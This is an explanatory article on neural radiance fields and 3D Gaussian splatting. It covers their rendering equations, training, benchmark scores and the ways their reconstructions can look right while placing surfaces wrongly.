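# Neural radiance fields as representations of 3D scenes, and how their reconstructions fail

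## What a neural field is and what it is fitted to

A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a computer model of a three-dimensional scene, learned from ordinary photographs. It can produce pictures of the scene, called novel views, from positions where no photograph was taken. *NeRF* (Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method, and roboticists and developers of driving software soon adopted it. A later method, 3D Gaussian splatting (3DGS), does the same with a large collection of semi-transparent ellipsoids instead of a neural network. Both are called radiance fields.

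Radiance fields learn what a scene looks like, but rendering a scene accurately does not guarantee that they place its surfaces correctly. A robot that uses one to plan a path needs accurate surface positions. Much of the research on how these models fail concerns this difference between appearance and geometry.

### Fields and lists

*Neural Fields in Visual Computing and Beyond* (Xie, Takikawa and colleagues, 2021) defines a field, a term from physics, as a quantity that has a value at every coordinate in space, time or both. Temperature in a room is a field because every point has a temperature. A neural field is a field that a neural network represents, wholly or in part. The network takes coordinates as input and outputs the quantity there. The scene is stored in the network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers, and the file contains no list of surfaces. By this definition, a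 network that outputs a whole 3D grid at once is not a neural field, because it never takes a coordinate as input.

Older methods store a shape as lists, and they differ in how easily one can tell whether a given point lies inside a solid object.

| Representation | What it stores | How to tell whether a point is occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Point cloud | Positions of sample points on surfaces | No direct way; one must first build a surface through the points |
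| Mesh | Corner points and the triangles that join them | Draw a line from the point to somewhere far outside and count the triangles it crosses; an odd count means inside, provided the mesh has no holes |
| Voxel grid | A value for each small cube of space | Look up the cube that contains the point |
| Neural field of a shape | The weights of a network | Run the network on the point's coordinates |

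Voxel grids make lookup easy but use a lot of memory. Halving the width of the cubes multiplies their number by eight. Mescheder, Oechsle and colleagues (2018), in *Occupancy Networks*, wrote that this growth limited simple voxel methods to grids of 32 or 64 cubes a side. A grid with 512 cubes a side takes 16.8 megabytes at one bit per cube. Park, Florence and colleagues (2019), in *DeepSDF*, used a 7.4-megabyte network to represent thousands of chairs, with a short code as an extra input to specify which chair.

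The memory that a neural field needs depends on its number of weights, and one can query it at arbitrarily close points. But finer queries will not reveal detail that the network failed to learn, and every query requires a pass through the network.

### A sphere at three points

DeepSDF stores a signed distance field. At each point, its value is the distance to the nearest surface, with a minus sign if the point is inside the object. For a sphere of radius 1 metre around the origin the field has a simple formula:

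$$f(x,y,z) = \sqrt{x^2+y^2+z^2} - 1$$

At the centre, (0, 0, 0), the value is −1, so this point is inside, one metre from the surface. At (0.6, 0.8, 0) the value is 0, so this point is on the surface. At (0, 3, 4) it is 5 − 1 = 4, so this point is outside, four metres from the surface. The surface is the set of all points where the value is zero.

An occupancy field records only whether a point is inside or outside, so its value is 1 at the centre of the sphere and 0 at (0, 3, 4). The occupancy network of Mescheder and colleagues outputs a probability between 0 and 1, and the surface is where that probability crosses a threshold the user chooses. The distance carries more information. A distance of 4 means that no part of the sphere is within four metres of that point, which is useful to anything that has to move. With an occupancy of 0, the nearest obstacle could be a metre or a millimetre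 away.

No one has a formula for the shape of a chair, so a network is trained to approximate one. Park and colleagues took existing 3D models, sampled points in and around each, computed the true signed distance at every sample and adjusted the weights until the network's output matched. Their loss ignored differences among distances beyond a cut-off, so the network could use its capacity near the surface. Mescheder and colleagues trained their network similarly, but on labels marking points as inside or outside the object. To extract a mesh, they queried the network on a coarse grid, subdivided only the cubes with some corners inside the object and others outside, and repeated until the surface was fine enough, which took about three seconds per object.

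Both methods require the true 3D shape to be known already, a requirement that Mildenhall and colleagues singled out. In practice, the shapes came from libraries of computer-made models, so the methods work for chairs in a library but not for a kitchen that nobody has modelled.

### Learning from photographs

Several groups had relaxed this requirement before NeRF by training shape networks on images, but according to Mildenhall and colleagues, the results were oversmoothed and limited to simple shapes. Their own network outputs a colour and a volume density, which is the rate per unit length at which a point in space stops a ray of light. Density depends only on location, while colour may also depend on viewing direction, so a highlight can move across a polished table as the viewer walks past while the table stays in place.

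To fit the field, the program renders pixels by adding up density and colour along each camera ray, compares them with the photographed pixels, and changes the weights to reduce the difference, called the photometric loss. No one supplies the position of any surface. In 2020, fitting took one to two days on a single graphics processor, and each new scene had to be fitted from scratch. The finished weights took up about 5 megabytes, less than the photographs themselves.

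As well as the photographs, fitting requires the camera pose for each one, meaning the camera's position and orientation, and lens properties such as focal length. The program uses these to work out which ray belongs to which pixel. Synthetic scenes come with exact poses. For real scenes, Mildenhall and colleagues used COLMAP, a research program for structure from motion, which is the estimation of camera poses from the photographs themselves.

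COLMAP's *Tutorial* divides structure from motion into three stages. The program first finds distinctive spots in each image, such as the corner of a window frame. It then matches the same spots across images and discards matches that do not fit a consistent camera geometry. Finally, it starts a reconstruction from one pair of images and adds the others one by one, working out each camera's pose and the 3D positions of the matched spots. It repeatedly refines all the poses and points together as it goes, which is called bundle adjustment. The result is a pose for each photograph and a sparse cloud of 3D points.

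Meza, Oswald and Sattler (2026) note in *Benchmarking Efficient & Effective Camera Pose Estimation Strategies for Novel View Synthesis* that the camera poses are correct only up to a similarity transformation, which leaves the overall position, orientation and scale arbitrary. Photographs of a house and of an exact scale model of it could therefore yield the same reconstruction. A robot that works in metres has to get the scale from another source, such as an object of known length.

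The manual's advice to photographers suggests where the process fails. It recommends textured surfaces, similar lighting throughout, and at least three images of every object, taken a few steps apart rather than by turning on the spot. It warns against shiny surfaces, white walls and empty desks, all of which are common in ordinary offices.

Since 2025, several neural networks have been built to replace this procedure by predicting every pose in a single pass. Meza and colleagues tested six of them on 25 scenes with poses known to the millimetre. COLMAP placed 77% of the views within 1 degree and 5 centimetres of their true poses, in about 88 seconds per scene. VGGT-Ω, the best of the networks, placed 55% within the same tolerance in two seconds. With a looser tolerance of 5 degrees and 10 centimetres, it was slightly ahead of COLMAP, 85% to 83%. COLMAP is therefore still better when poses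 must be precise, though the networks find approximate ones much faster. *When pose graphs are not enough* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and describes COLMAP as the default first step for splatting.

### A scene that holds still

A NeRF has no input for time. It stores one density for each location and one colour for each location and direction, so the method assumes that nothing in the scene moved while the photographs were taken. If somebody moved a chair halfway through, half of the photographs require density where the other half require empty space. The lighting must also stay constant, because a passing cloud changes the colour of a wall seen from the same direction, and the basic model can store only one colour for it. *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same inputs, images of a static scene with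 cameras calibrated by structure from motion, and the original 3DGS method makes both assumptions too.

The standard test scenes meet these conditions. Meza and colleagues describe theirs as captures from controlled environments with consistent illumination and good overlap between views. A high score on such scenes is evidence that a method works on careful captures, but not that it will work on a phone video of a busy street.

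### How researchers score the pictures

To test a radiance field, researchers usually hold back some of the photographs, render the scene from the same poses and compare. Three scores are standard. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between rendered and real pixel values:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \cdot \log_{10}\left(\frac{\text{MAX}^2}{\text{MSE}}\right)$$

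MAX is the largest value a pixel can take. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mean squared error of 0.01 gives 10 · log₁₀(1/0.01) = 20 decibels (dB). That corresponds to a typical error of a tenth of the full brightness range, which is easy to see. Each further 10 dB means a tenfold drop in squared error. The original NeRF averaged 31.0 dB on synthetic objects and 26.5 dB on real scenes.

Camera poses strongly affect this number. On the nine scenes of Mip-NeRF 360, a common benchmark, Meza and colleagues measured 27.7 dB for a 3DGS model with COLMAP's poses and 21.7 dB with poses from the network VGGT-Ω, which means roughly four times the squared error. For a NeRF, the figures were 25.9 and 18.5 dB. When they refined VGGT-Ω's poses with bundle adjustment before fitting 3DGS, the result beat every COLMAP setting they tried on eight of the nine scenes.

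The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small neighbourhoods of the two images, and equals 1 for a perfect match. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) runs both images through a pretrained neural network and measures the distance between their internal features, so lower is better. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), which introduced LPIPS, calibrated such features on a large collection of human similarity judgements and found that they matched human perception much better than PSNR or SSIM.

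The scores can rank methods differently. On real scenes, the original NeRF beat an older method, Local Light Field Fusion, on PSNR and SSIM but lost to it on LPIPS. All three scores compare images and don't measure geometry, so a wall rendered with the right colours at the wrong depth gets the same score for that view as one at the right depth.

Many papers report only image scores, probably because these need only photographs held back from fitting, whereas measuring geometry requires a true shape to compare with, from a laser scan or a synthetic scene. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Geometric Accuracy in NeRF and Gaussian Splatting*, Zieliński, Vykysalý and colleagues (2026) object that the usual scores often don't reflect the accuracy of the surface, which a robot needs to grasp objects, and offer a benchmark of 19 scenes that measures it. *2D GauSS-MI* (2026), on 3DGS, reports image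 and geometric quality separately. Its geometric scores include the error in rendered depth and an F-score based on how much of the reconstructed and true surfaces lies within 5 centimetres of each other.

Geometric scores also have problems. *GauU-Scene V2* (2024) compared 3DGS models with laser scans and found a gap between image scores and geometry, but it called its own geometric measure unreliable because the measure treated the centre of each ellipsoid as a point on the surface.

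### From 2019 to the present

Xie and colleagues trace neural fields back two decades before their survey, though most of the 250 papers they cover date from the last two years of that period. The recent wave of work began with representations of shape, when the occupancy network and DeepSDF papers appeared within weeks of each other around the start of 2019. NeRF followed in March 2020, and much of the research over the next three years aimed to make it faster or sharper. By 2022 some methods stored most of the information in grids instead of the network, and one, Plenoxels, used no network at all. The sharpest NeRF of the time still needed up to 48 hours of training.

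Kerbl and colleagues ended that trade-off in 2023. Their 3DGS models represent a scene with one to five million ellipsoids, initialized from the sparse points that structure from motion already produces. The models matched the best NeRF's image quality after less than an hour of training and rendered at least 30 high-definition frames per second. 3DGS is not strictly a neural field, since it contains no network, although Irshad, Comi and colleagues count it as one in *Neural Fields in Robotics* (2024). Much recent work uses 3DGS instead of NeRF, and a finding about one may not hold for the other.

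According to the same survey, robots use these models to locate cameras and objects, grasp things, navigate and reason about physical contact. *Measurable Semantic 3D Gaussian Splatting with Joint Region and Depth Supervision* (2026) applies 3DGS to building inspection. *GASE* (2026) uses 3DGS to turn captures of real places into simulated environments for robots, and chooses COLMAP over the one-pass networks for its precision. In driving, developers use radiance fields to build photorealistic simulators in which software can drive through a reconstruction of a real street.

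## How density and colour along a ray become an image

Written as a function, a NeRF turns a position **x** and a viewing direction **d** into a colour **c** and a volume density σ:

$$F(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{d}) = (\mathbf{c}, \sigma)$$

Mildenhall and colleagues implemented F as a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next. The position goes through eight layers of 256 units each, which output the density and 256 other numbers. One more layer combines those numbers with the viewing direction, and the network then outputs red, green and blue. Density cannot vary with viewing direction because the network computes it from position alone.

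The network assigns each position a single density, regardless of viewing direction, so a point that blocks one camera's rays also blocks any other camera's rays that pass through it. The photographs therefore constrain one another. If density could vary with direction, the network could reproduce every photograph exactly without representing the scene's shape. It could place a flat copy of each photograph just in front of the camera that took it, opaque from that camera's direction and transparent from every other.

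Colour needs to depend on viewing direction. When Mildenhall and colleagues removed the direction input, the average PSNR on their synthetic objects fell from 31.0 to 27.7 dB. But letting colour vary with direction is also one reason wrong geometry can still fit the photographs.

### From density to a pixel

NeRF takes its rendering rule from classical volume rendering, a technique for drawing things like smoke. *Volume Rendering Digest (for NeRF)* (Tagliasacchi and Mildenhall, 2022) derives the rule by treating the scene as a cloud of particles that emit and absorb light but do not scatter it. The model has no separate light sources, so it represents a shadow on a floor as a darker colour in the floor itself.

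Take a ray that leaves the camera through one pixel, and let t be the distance along it. In a short step dt, the chance of hitting a particle is σ(t)dt. The transmittance T(t) is the chance that the ray gets as far as t without hitting anything. To get as far as t + dt, it must reach t and then survive one more step:

$$T(t+dt) = T(t)\,(1 - \sigma(t)\,dt)$$

Rearranged, this says that the slope of T is −σT. With T(0) = 1, the solution is

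$$T(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t \sigma(s)\,ds\right)$$

To stop at t, the ray has to reach t and then hit something there, so the probability density for stopping at t is T(t)σ(t). The pixel's colour is the average of the colours along the ray, weighted by that probability:

$$C = \int T(t)\,\sigma(t)\,\mathbf{c}(t)\,dt$$

A computer cannot query the network at every point, so it cuts the ray into N segments of length δᵢ and treats density and colour as constant within each. A ray that enters segment i stops inside it with probability αᵢ = 1 − exp(−σᵢδᵢ). Transmittance multiplies from one segment to the next, and the integral becomes a sum:

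$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathbf{c}_i, \qquad w_i = T_i\,(1 - e^{-\sigma_i\delta_i}), \qquad T_i = \exp\Big(-\sum_{j<i}\sigma_j\delta_j\Big)$$

Suppose a ray crosses a thin grey haze at 2 metres, a red board at 3 metres and a blue wall at 6 metres, with clear air between them. Each occupies one 10-centimetre segment, and their densities are 1, 20 and 50 per metre, so the products σδ are 0.1, 2 and 5. Clear air has zero density, so its segments have zero weight.

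| Segment | Distance | σδ | Chance of getting there, T | Chance of stopping on arrival, α | Weight, w = Tα |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey haze | 2 m | 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Red board | 3 m | 2 | 0.905 | 0.865 | 0.782 |
| Blue wall | 6 m | 5 | 0.122 | 0.993 | 0.122 |

The wall is denser than the board but has less than a sixth of the board's weight, because the board hides most of it. The weights add up to 0.999, and the remaining 0.001 is the chance that the ray passes through everything. If the haze has the colour (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the board (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and the wall (0.1, 0.1, 0.9), the red value of the pixel is 0.095 × 0.5 + 0.782 × 0.9 + 0.122 × 0.1 = 0.76. The pixel's full colour is (0.76, 0.14, 0.24), a slightly purplish red.

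The same weights can average distances instead of colours. The result is the expected depth:

$$D = \sum_i w_i\,t_i = 0.095 \times 2 + 0.782 \times 3 + 0.122 \times 6 \approx 3.27 \text{ metres}$$

The expected depth falls in empty space, 27 centimetres behind the board, because the wall's small weight shifts the average back. Expected depth is a good estimate of a surface's depth only when one short stretch of the ray has nearly all the weight. An alternative is the distance at which transmittance drops below one half, which here is at the board.

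The weights also depend on where the samples fall, because each sample's density is applied to a whole segment. *NeRF Revisited* (2023) treats this dependence as a source of instability and instead lets density vary linearly between samples. The exponent for a segment then uses the mean of the densities at its two ends.

### Fitting the network

At the start the network's weights are random and its renderings are meaningless. Training repeats the following steps, with the settings that Mildenhall and colleagues used:

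1. Pick 4,096 pixels at random from all the photographs, and use the camera poses to work out the ray through each.
2. Divide every ray into 64 equal bins and pick one random point in each bin. With fixed points, the network would only ever learn the scene at those points.
3. Run a "coarse" network at the 64 points and compute the weights wᵢ.
4. Treat these weights as probabilities and draw 128 more points from them.
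5. Run a second, "fine" network at all 192 points and compute the pixel's colour.
6. Compare both networks' colours with the photograph, and adjust both to reduce the error.

The error is the photometric loss, summed over the rays r in the batch:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{r} \left\lVert \hat{C}_{\text{coarse}}(r) - C(r) \right\rVert^2 + \left\lVert \hat{C}_{\text{fine}}(r) - C(r) \right\rVert^2$$

Step 4 avoids wasting computation on empty space. On the ray above, about 100 of the 128 extra points would land on the board, 16 on the wall, 12 in the haze and none in clear air. When Mildenhall and colleagues replaced the two stages with a single pass of 256 points, the score fell by about 1 dB. But the extra points go only where the coarse network already has density. If the 64 bins cover six metres, each is about 9 centimetres long, so the random point in a bin lands inside a cable one centimetre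 thick only about one time in nine.

The original method was slow because it needed so many network queries. Each ray takes 256 queries, so a batch takes about a million, and training runs for 100,000 to 300,000 batches. Rendering one 800 by 800 pixel image takes 164 million queries.

Every operation in the sum has a derivative, so the program can calculate how each density and colour affects the error. For colour, the derivative of the pixel with respect to cᵢ is just the weight wᵢ. For the density of segment k, differentiating the sum gives

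$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial(\sigma_k\delta_k)} = T_{k+1}\,\mathbf{c}_k - \sum_{i>k} w_i\,\mathbf{c}_i$$

The first term is the colour the pixel gains when segment k becomes denser, and the second is the colour it loses from everything behind the segment. For the haze, the red value of this derivative is 0.905 × 0.5 − 0.716 = −0.26, so thickening the haze makes the pixel less red. If the photographed pixel has a red value above 0.76, training will thin the haze.

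### What the loss leaves out

The photometric loss has no term for depth or for solid objects, so training changes density only to bring rendered pixels closer to the photographs. A single opaque surface at 3 metres, coloured (0.76, 0.14, 0.24), would produce the same pixel as the haze, board and wall together. Only rays that cross the same space from other directions can distinguish the two scenes.

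The training data also doesn't show which parts of the scene are empty. A laser scanner that measures a wall at 6 metres also establishes that the air in front of it is clear, but a pixel in a photograph contains no distance measurement. Training can remove density from a region only when that density would make a pixel's colour wrong. By the formula above, density with the same colour as everything behind it has almost no effect, so a white blob in front of a white wall can survive training. Researchers call density left in empty space a floater. Behind an opaque surface, transmittance is close to zero and so is the derivative. If no camera has a clear view of a region, its density is whatever the network happens to output.

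Every pixel has the same weight in the loss. A cable one pixel wide across an 800-by-800 photograph covers 800 of its 640,000 pixels, about an eighth of one percent, so omitting it barely increases the loss, even though a drone could crash into the cable. If a passer-by fills a tenth of a photograph, training fits the model to those pixels just as it does to the pixels of the building behind. Because the loss squares each error, large errors count disproportionately, and a pixel that is off by 0.4 adds as much as sixteen pixels that are each off by 0.1.

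### Why a plain network blurs detail

An MLP that takes raw coordinates as input produces blurred scenes. Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, explained this with the neural tangent kernel, a theory that approximates the training of a very wide network by a linear system. The theory splits the error into patterns, from broad shading to fine ripples, and each pattern shrinks at its own rate:

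$$\text{error}_i(t) \approx e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\,\text{error}_i(0)$$

Here t is the number of training steps, η is the size of each step and λᵢ is a constant for the pattern. For a plain MLP, λ falls steeply as the patterns get finer. If λ for a carpet's texture is a thousand times smaller than λ for its overall colour, the texture takes a thousand times as many steps to learn, and in practice training ends before then. This tendency to learn smooth patterns first is called spectral bias.

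NeRF's remedy is a positional encoding. Before a coordinate p enters the network, the program replaces it with sines and cosines of increasing frequency:

$$\gamma(p) = \left(\sin(2^0\pi p), \cos(2^0\pi p), \ldots, \sin(2^{L-1}\pi p), \cos(2^{L-1}\pi p)\right)$$

With L = 10, three coordinates become 60 numbers. In a scene whose coordinates run from −1 to 1, the points p = 0 and p = 0.001 are almost the same input to a plain network. The highest-frequency sine goes from 0 to almost 1 between them, so the network can give them different colours much more easily.

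Tancik and colleagues called such inputs Fourier features and measured their effect. They trained networks on a quarter of an image's pixels and tested them on the rest. Replacing raw coordinates with a tuned positional encoding raised PSNR from 19.3 to 25.0 dB for photographs and from 18.4 to 27.6 dB for images of text. Random frequencies in all directions reached 25.6 and 30.5 dB. On a simplified NeRF, PSNR rose from 22.4 dB with raw coordinates to 25.3 dB with positional encoding and 25.5 dB with random frequencies.

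Adding frequencies helps only up to a point. In one-dimensional tests, a network given too wide a range of frequencies fitted the training points quickly but did worse between them. Mildenhall and colleagues found something similar, with a PSNR of 30.6 dB for 5 frequencies, 31.0 dB for 10 and 30.8 dB for 15.

Sitzmann, Martel and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Neural Representations with Periodic Activation Functions*, changed the network instead of its input. Most MLPs pass each unit's total through a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Their network, SIREN, uses a sine in every layer:

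$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{next}} = \sin(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b})$$

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere. A SIREN is a network that uses sine activations. The derivative of a sine is a shifted sine, so every derivative of a SIREN is as detailed as the SIREN itself. Accurate derivatives matter for signed distance fields, where the first derivative gives the direction the surface faces. On one photograph, SIREN and a ReLU network with positional encoding both reproduced the image, but only SIREN also reproduced its derivatives. On a short video, SIREN scored about 5 dB higher than a ReLU network.

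SIREN depends on carefully chosen starting weights, and poor choices gave worse accuracy and slower training. In a layer with n inputs, Sitzmann and colleagues draw weights at random between −√(6/n) and √(6/n), which keeps the spread of values the same from layer to layer. They also multiply the first layer's weights by 30 so that its sines go through several cycles across the scene. *Implicit Neural Representations* (2026), a review, therefore describes SIREN as a coordinated design, not just a different activation function.

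### Storing detail in a grid

Both of these remedies keep the scene in the weights of one network, so every training step has to update all of them. Müller, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Instant Neural Graphics Primitives with a Multiresolution Hash Encoding*, moved most of the scene into tables of adjustable numbers. Their method, known as Instant-NGP, lays 16 grids over the scene, from a coarse one with 16 cells a side to a fine one with about 2,048. To query a point, the program

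- finds the cell that contains the point in each grid,
- looks up two stored numbers at each of the cell's eight corners,
- blends the corner values according to how close the point is to each corner, and
- passes the resulting 32 numbers to a very small network, which outputs density and colour.

A training sample then changes only eight table entries per grid, plus the small network.

The finest grid has more than eight billion corners, far too many to store, so a hash function assigns each corner a position in a table of limited size by scrambling its coordinates. With 524,288 entries, the largest table that ran at full speed on the group's graphics card, about 16,000 corners share each entry. The method has no explicit step for resolving these collisions. When two points share an entry, training averages their gradients. A point on a visible surface has a much larger gradient than one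 in empty air, so the entry is fitted mainly to the surface. This works because few cells touch a visible surface, only 2.6% in one example with 128 cells a side.

On the synthetic NeRF objects, Instant-NGP reached 31.4 dB after 15 seconds of training and 33.2 dB after five minutes, while the original NeRF reached 31.0 dB after many hours. Müller and colleagues also ran the same software with the old positional encoding and a large network, and credited the hash tables and smaller network with a speed-up of 20 to 60 times. Instant-NGP did worse on shiny materials, which they attributed to its small network. Hash collisions also leave a fine grain, most visible on surfaces from signed distance fields.

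To save time, the program keeps a coarse grid that records which cells of the scene are empty, and it places few samples in those cells. It marks a cell as empty when the model's own density there is low, so the grid can't serve as an independent check for floaters.

### Cones instead of rays

A pixel records light from a cone that widens with distance, but NeRF models that cone as an infinitely thin ray. When a camera moves back, each pixel should average over a larger patch of the scene. NeRF still samples single points, so fine patterns turn into jagged edges and false textures, an error called aliasing. Training on near and far photographs together causes another problem. The same point should look sharp in the near photograph and averaged in the far one, but the network receives the same input for both.

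Barron, Mildenhall and colleagues (2021), in *Mip-NeRF*, cut the cone into short sections, approximate each with a Gaussian blob, and feed the network the average of the positional encoding over the blob. For a blob with mean μ and standard deviation s, the average of a wave with frequency 2ᵏ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sin(2^k x)] = \sin(2^k\mu)\,e^{-\frac{1}{2}(2^k s)^2}$$

The exponential factor suppresses waves that are too fine for the pixel. For s = 0.001 and a frequency of 512, the factor is 0.88, so most of the detail remains. At ten times the distance, s is 0.01 and the factor is about two millionths. The network's input now depends on the size of the region it has to describe.

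Barron and colleagues point out that the flaw did not show up in NeRF's synthetic test set because every camera was the same distance from the object. They added copies of the images at a half, a quarter and an eighth of the resolution. At an eighth, NeRF scored 22.5 dB and Mip-NeRF 35.6 dB. Mip-NeRF's average error was 60% lower than NeRF's across the whole set, and 17% lower on the original images. A NeRF that traced many rays per pixel was about as accurate as Mip-NeRF but took 22 times as long to render. Mip-NeRF's input includes scale, so one network could do both the coarse and the fine pass, which halved the number of weights.

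### 3D Gaussian splatting

3DGS replaces the network with a list. Each entry is a 3D Gaussian, an ellipsoid that is most opaque at its centre and fades outwards without a hard edge. Kerbl and colleagues store the position of the centre, three widths, a rotation, an opacity and 48 numbers that describe how the colour changes with viewing direction, 59 numbers in all. The widths form a matrix S and the rotation a matrix R, and together they give the ellipsoid's shape:

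$$\Sigma = R\,S\,S^T R^T$$

Keeping the widths and the rotation separate lets training change either one and still have a valid ellipsoid. Adjusting Σ directly could easily produce a matrix that doesn't describe an ellipsoid.

To render an image, the program projects each ellipsoid onto the image plane, where it becomes a soft-edged oval called a splat. It divides the image into tiles of 16 by 16 pixels, lists the splats that touch each tile and sorts them by depth. For every pixel, it goes through the tile's list from front to back and adds up colour until the pixel is practically opaque:

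$$C = \sum_i \mathbf{c}_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i}(1 - \alpha_j)$$

Here αᵢ is the ellipsoid's opacity multiplied by the height of its splat at that pixel. In NeRF, 1 − α equals exp(−σδ), so the product of these terms over the segments in front is the transmittance T, and the two sums are the same. Three splats with α values of 0.095, 0.865 and 0.993 would get the weights in the table above and produce the same purplish red.

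NeRF and 3D Gaussian splatting (3DGS) share the blending rule, the need for posed photographs and a loss that compares only images. The 3DGS loss gives 80% of the weight to the average absolute difference in colour and 20% to a term based on structural similarity (SSIM). Unlike NeRF, 3DGS has no network that takes a coordinate and returns the density there. It applies an ellipsoid's opacity once for each pixel the ellipsoid covers, however long the ray's path through it. To get a density at a point, one has to choose a rule for calculating it from nearby ellipsoids.

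The sorting is also an approximation, because the program orders whole ellipsoids by depth once per image, while the correct order of two overlapping ellipsoids can vary from pixel to pixel. When the camera moves and two large ellipsoids swap places in the list, the picture can visibly jump, an error called popping. Celarek and colleagues (2025), in *Does 3D Gaussian Splatting Need Accurate Volumetric Rendering?*, replaced such shortcuts with more exact volume rendering. This improved results for scenes with few Gaussians, but standard 3DGS did better with many. *StochasticSplats* (2025) avoids sorting by estimating the volume integral from random samples, and renders more than four times as fast at what its abstract calls reasonable quality.

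Training can move, stretch and recolour ellipsoids but cannot change how many there are, so Kerbl and colleagues interrupt it every 100 steps to add and remove some. If an ellipsoid's position keeps receiving large gradients, the region around it probably fits badly. The program copies such an ellipsoid if it is small, and replaces it with two ellipsoids 1.6 times smaller if it is large. It also deletes ellipsoids that are almost transparent. *Counting Contributions, Not Views* (2026) gives the usual opacity threshold for deletion as 0.005 and notes that the adding and removing stops halfway through training.

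To reduce floaters close to the cameras, a known problem, the program sets all opacities to nearly zero every 3,000 steps. Ellipsoids needed to reproduce the photographs soon become opaque again, while many floaters stay faint and fall below the threshold. But a floater that happens to improve a training image can also recover, because the only test is whether an ellipsoid improves the rendered colours.

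The starting points also affect image quality. When they were random instead of taken from structure from motion, the average PSNR on three outdoor scenes fell from 26.1 to 20.4 dB. Most of the degradation was in the background, and areas that few cameras covered had more floaters that training could not remove. Random starting points worked well for synthetic objects with cameras all around them.

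Explicit storage makes rendering much faster and files much larger. On the Mip-NeRF 360 scenes, 3DGS averaged 134 frames per second and 734 megabytes. The best NeRF of the time, also called Mip-NeRF 360, rendered 0.06 frames per second and took up 8.6 megabytes.

### Models of one scene and models of many

All the radiance fields described so far are scene-specific, so a NeRF of one kitchen contains nothing learned from other kitchens. A generalisable, or feed-forward, model is a network trained on many scenes that can produce a radiance field for a new scene in a single pass, without further fitting.

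*pixelNeRF* (2020) was an early method that trains on other scenes before reconstructing a new one. One network turns the input photographs into grids of features. To find the density and colour at a point, the program projects the point into each photograph, takes the features at that pixel and passes them, with the point's position, to a NeRF-style network. The method needs known camera poses but works with very few images, even one, because its networks have already learned what objects usually look like.

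Most recent models of this kind output Gaussians. According to *AA-Splat* (2026), one of them, MVSplat, estimates a depth for each pixel by comparing the input views, then centres a Gaussian at that depth. Two images of 512 by 512 pixels would give about half a million Gaussians, whether they showed a blank wall or a bookshelf. *SparseSplat* (2026) criticises this even spread as wasteful, since ordinary 3DGS concentrates its Gaussians where there is detail. It proposes placing Gaussians according to how much information each part of the image contains.

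Several models also work without camera poses. NoPoSplat needs true poses only during training, and its successor SPFSplat doesn't need them even then. AnySplat predicts the Gaussians and the cameras together, according to *ForeSplat* (2026).

A generalisable model can fill gaps that a scene-specific one cannot. If no photograph shows the back of a chair, a scene-specific model has no evidence about it and often leaves a hole or a smear, while a generalisable model can supply the kind of back that chairs usually have. This improves the picture, but the shape is a guess based on other chairs. Even where the photographs do show a surface, the model predicts its position in a single pass, without comparing the result with the images. *InfiniSplat v2* (2026) adds this comparison. It starts from predicted 3D points, which it describes as imperfect, renders the input views and uses the errors to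 refine the Gaussians. Their centres stay fixed, so the refinement can correct how a misplaced surface looks but cannot move it to the right place.

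## Correct images and correct geometry

Photometric fit is how closely a model's renderings match photographs, and geometric accuracy is how closely its surfaces match the real ones. Gottwald, Heinert and Rottmann (2025) call the corresponding errors rendering error and depth error in *Uncertainty Estimation for Novel Views in Gaussian Splatting*. They note that the ellipsoids of a 3DGS model often do not line up with the scene's geometry even where its images look correct.

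Zieliński and colleagues compare a point cloud from the model with one from a laser scan, and define the usual scores of geometric accuracy. Chamfer distance is the average distance from each point in one cloud to the nearest point in the other, calculated separately for each direction. Precision is the share of reconstructed points within a chosen tolerance of the scan, and recall is the share of scan points within that tolerance of the reconstruction. F1, also called the F-score, is their harmonic mean.

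Suppose a model contains two copies of a wall, one in the right place and one a metre in front of it, each with the same number of points. Every scan point has a reconstructed point nearby, so recall is 100%. But half of the model's points are a metre from the scan, so precision is 50% and the Chamfer distance from model to scan is half a metre.

### The shape-radiance ambiguity

Zhang, Riegler and colleagues (2020), in *NeRF++*, used a thought experiment to show that a radiance field can reproduce every training photograph while having the wrong shape. An opaque sphere replaces the whole scene. The ray through each pixel of each photograph hits the sphere at some point, and that point is given the pixel's colour, but only as seen from that direction. Two cameras that look at the same point see it from different directions, so their colours never conflict. The sphere therefore matches every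 photograph exactly, whatever the real scene looked like. They called this the shape-radiance ambiguity.

They also fixed a NeRF's density to a sphere and trained only its colours on 50 synthetic images of a toy bulldozer. The model reproduced the training images very well but failed on new views, because the training images did not determine the sphere's colours from directions between the training views.

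Before NeRF, Kutulakos and Seitz (2000) proved in *A Theory of Shape by Space Carving* that for some scenes infinitely many shapes reproduce any finite set of photographs exactly. If colour can vary freely with direction, only outlines constrain the shape. The object must then lie inside its visual hull, the region left after cutting away everything that at least one photograph shows as background. The hollow of a bowl never appears in an outline, so the hull fills it in. Knowing how the surface reflects light, for example that it is matte, rules out more shapes. Kutulakos and Seitz's algorithm removes everything inconsistent with the photographs and ends with the largest shape that still fits, which contains all the others.

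Trained NeRFs usually do much better than the sphere. Zhang and colleagues suggested that this is because the right shape is easier for the network to fit. A wrong surface needs colours that change abruptly with viewing direction, while the right surface usually needs only gradual changes, or none if it is matte. NeRF's network cannot easily represent abrupt changes because the viewing direction enters close to its last layer, in a coarse encoding. In their version, the finest wave in the direction encoding repeats about every 22 degrees, and the position encoding has waves 64 times finer.

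To test this, they fed the viewing direction into the first layer of the colour network, with the same fine encoding as position. On three photographed objects, PSNR fell by an average of 4.0 dB for new views between the training cameras and 4.4 dB for those beyond them. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because they scored images and did not measure surfaces.

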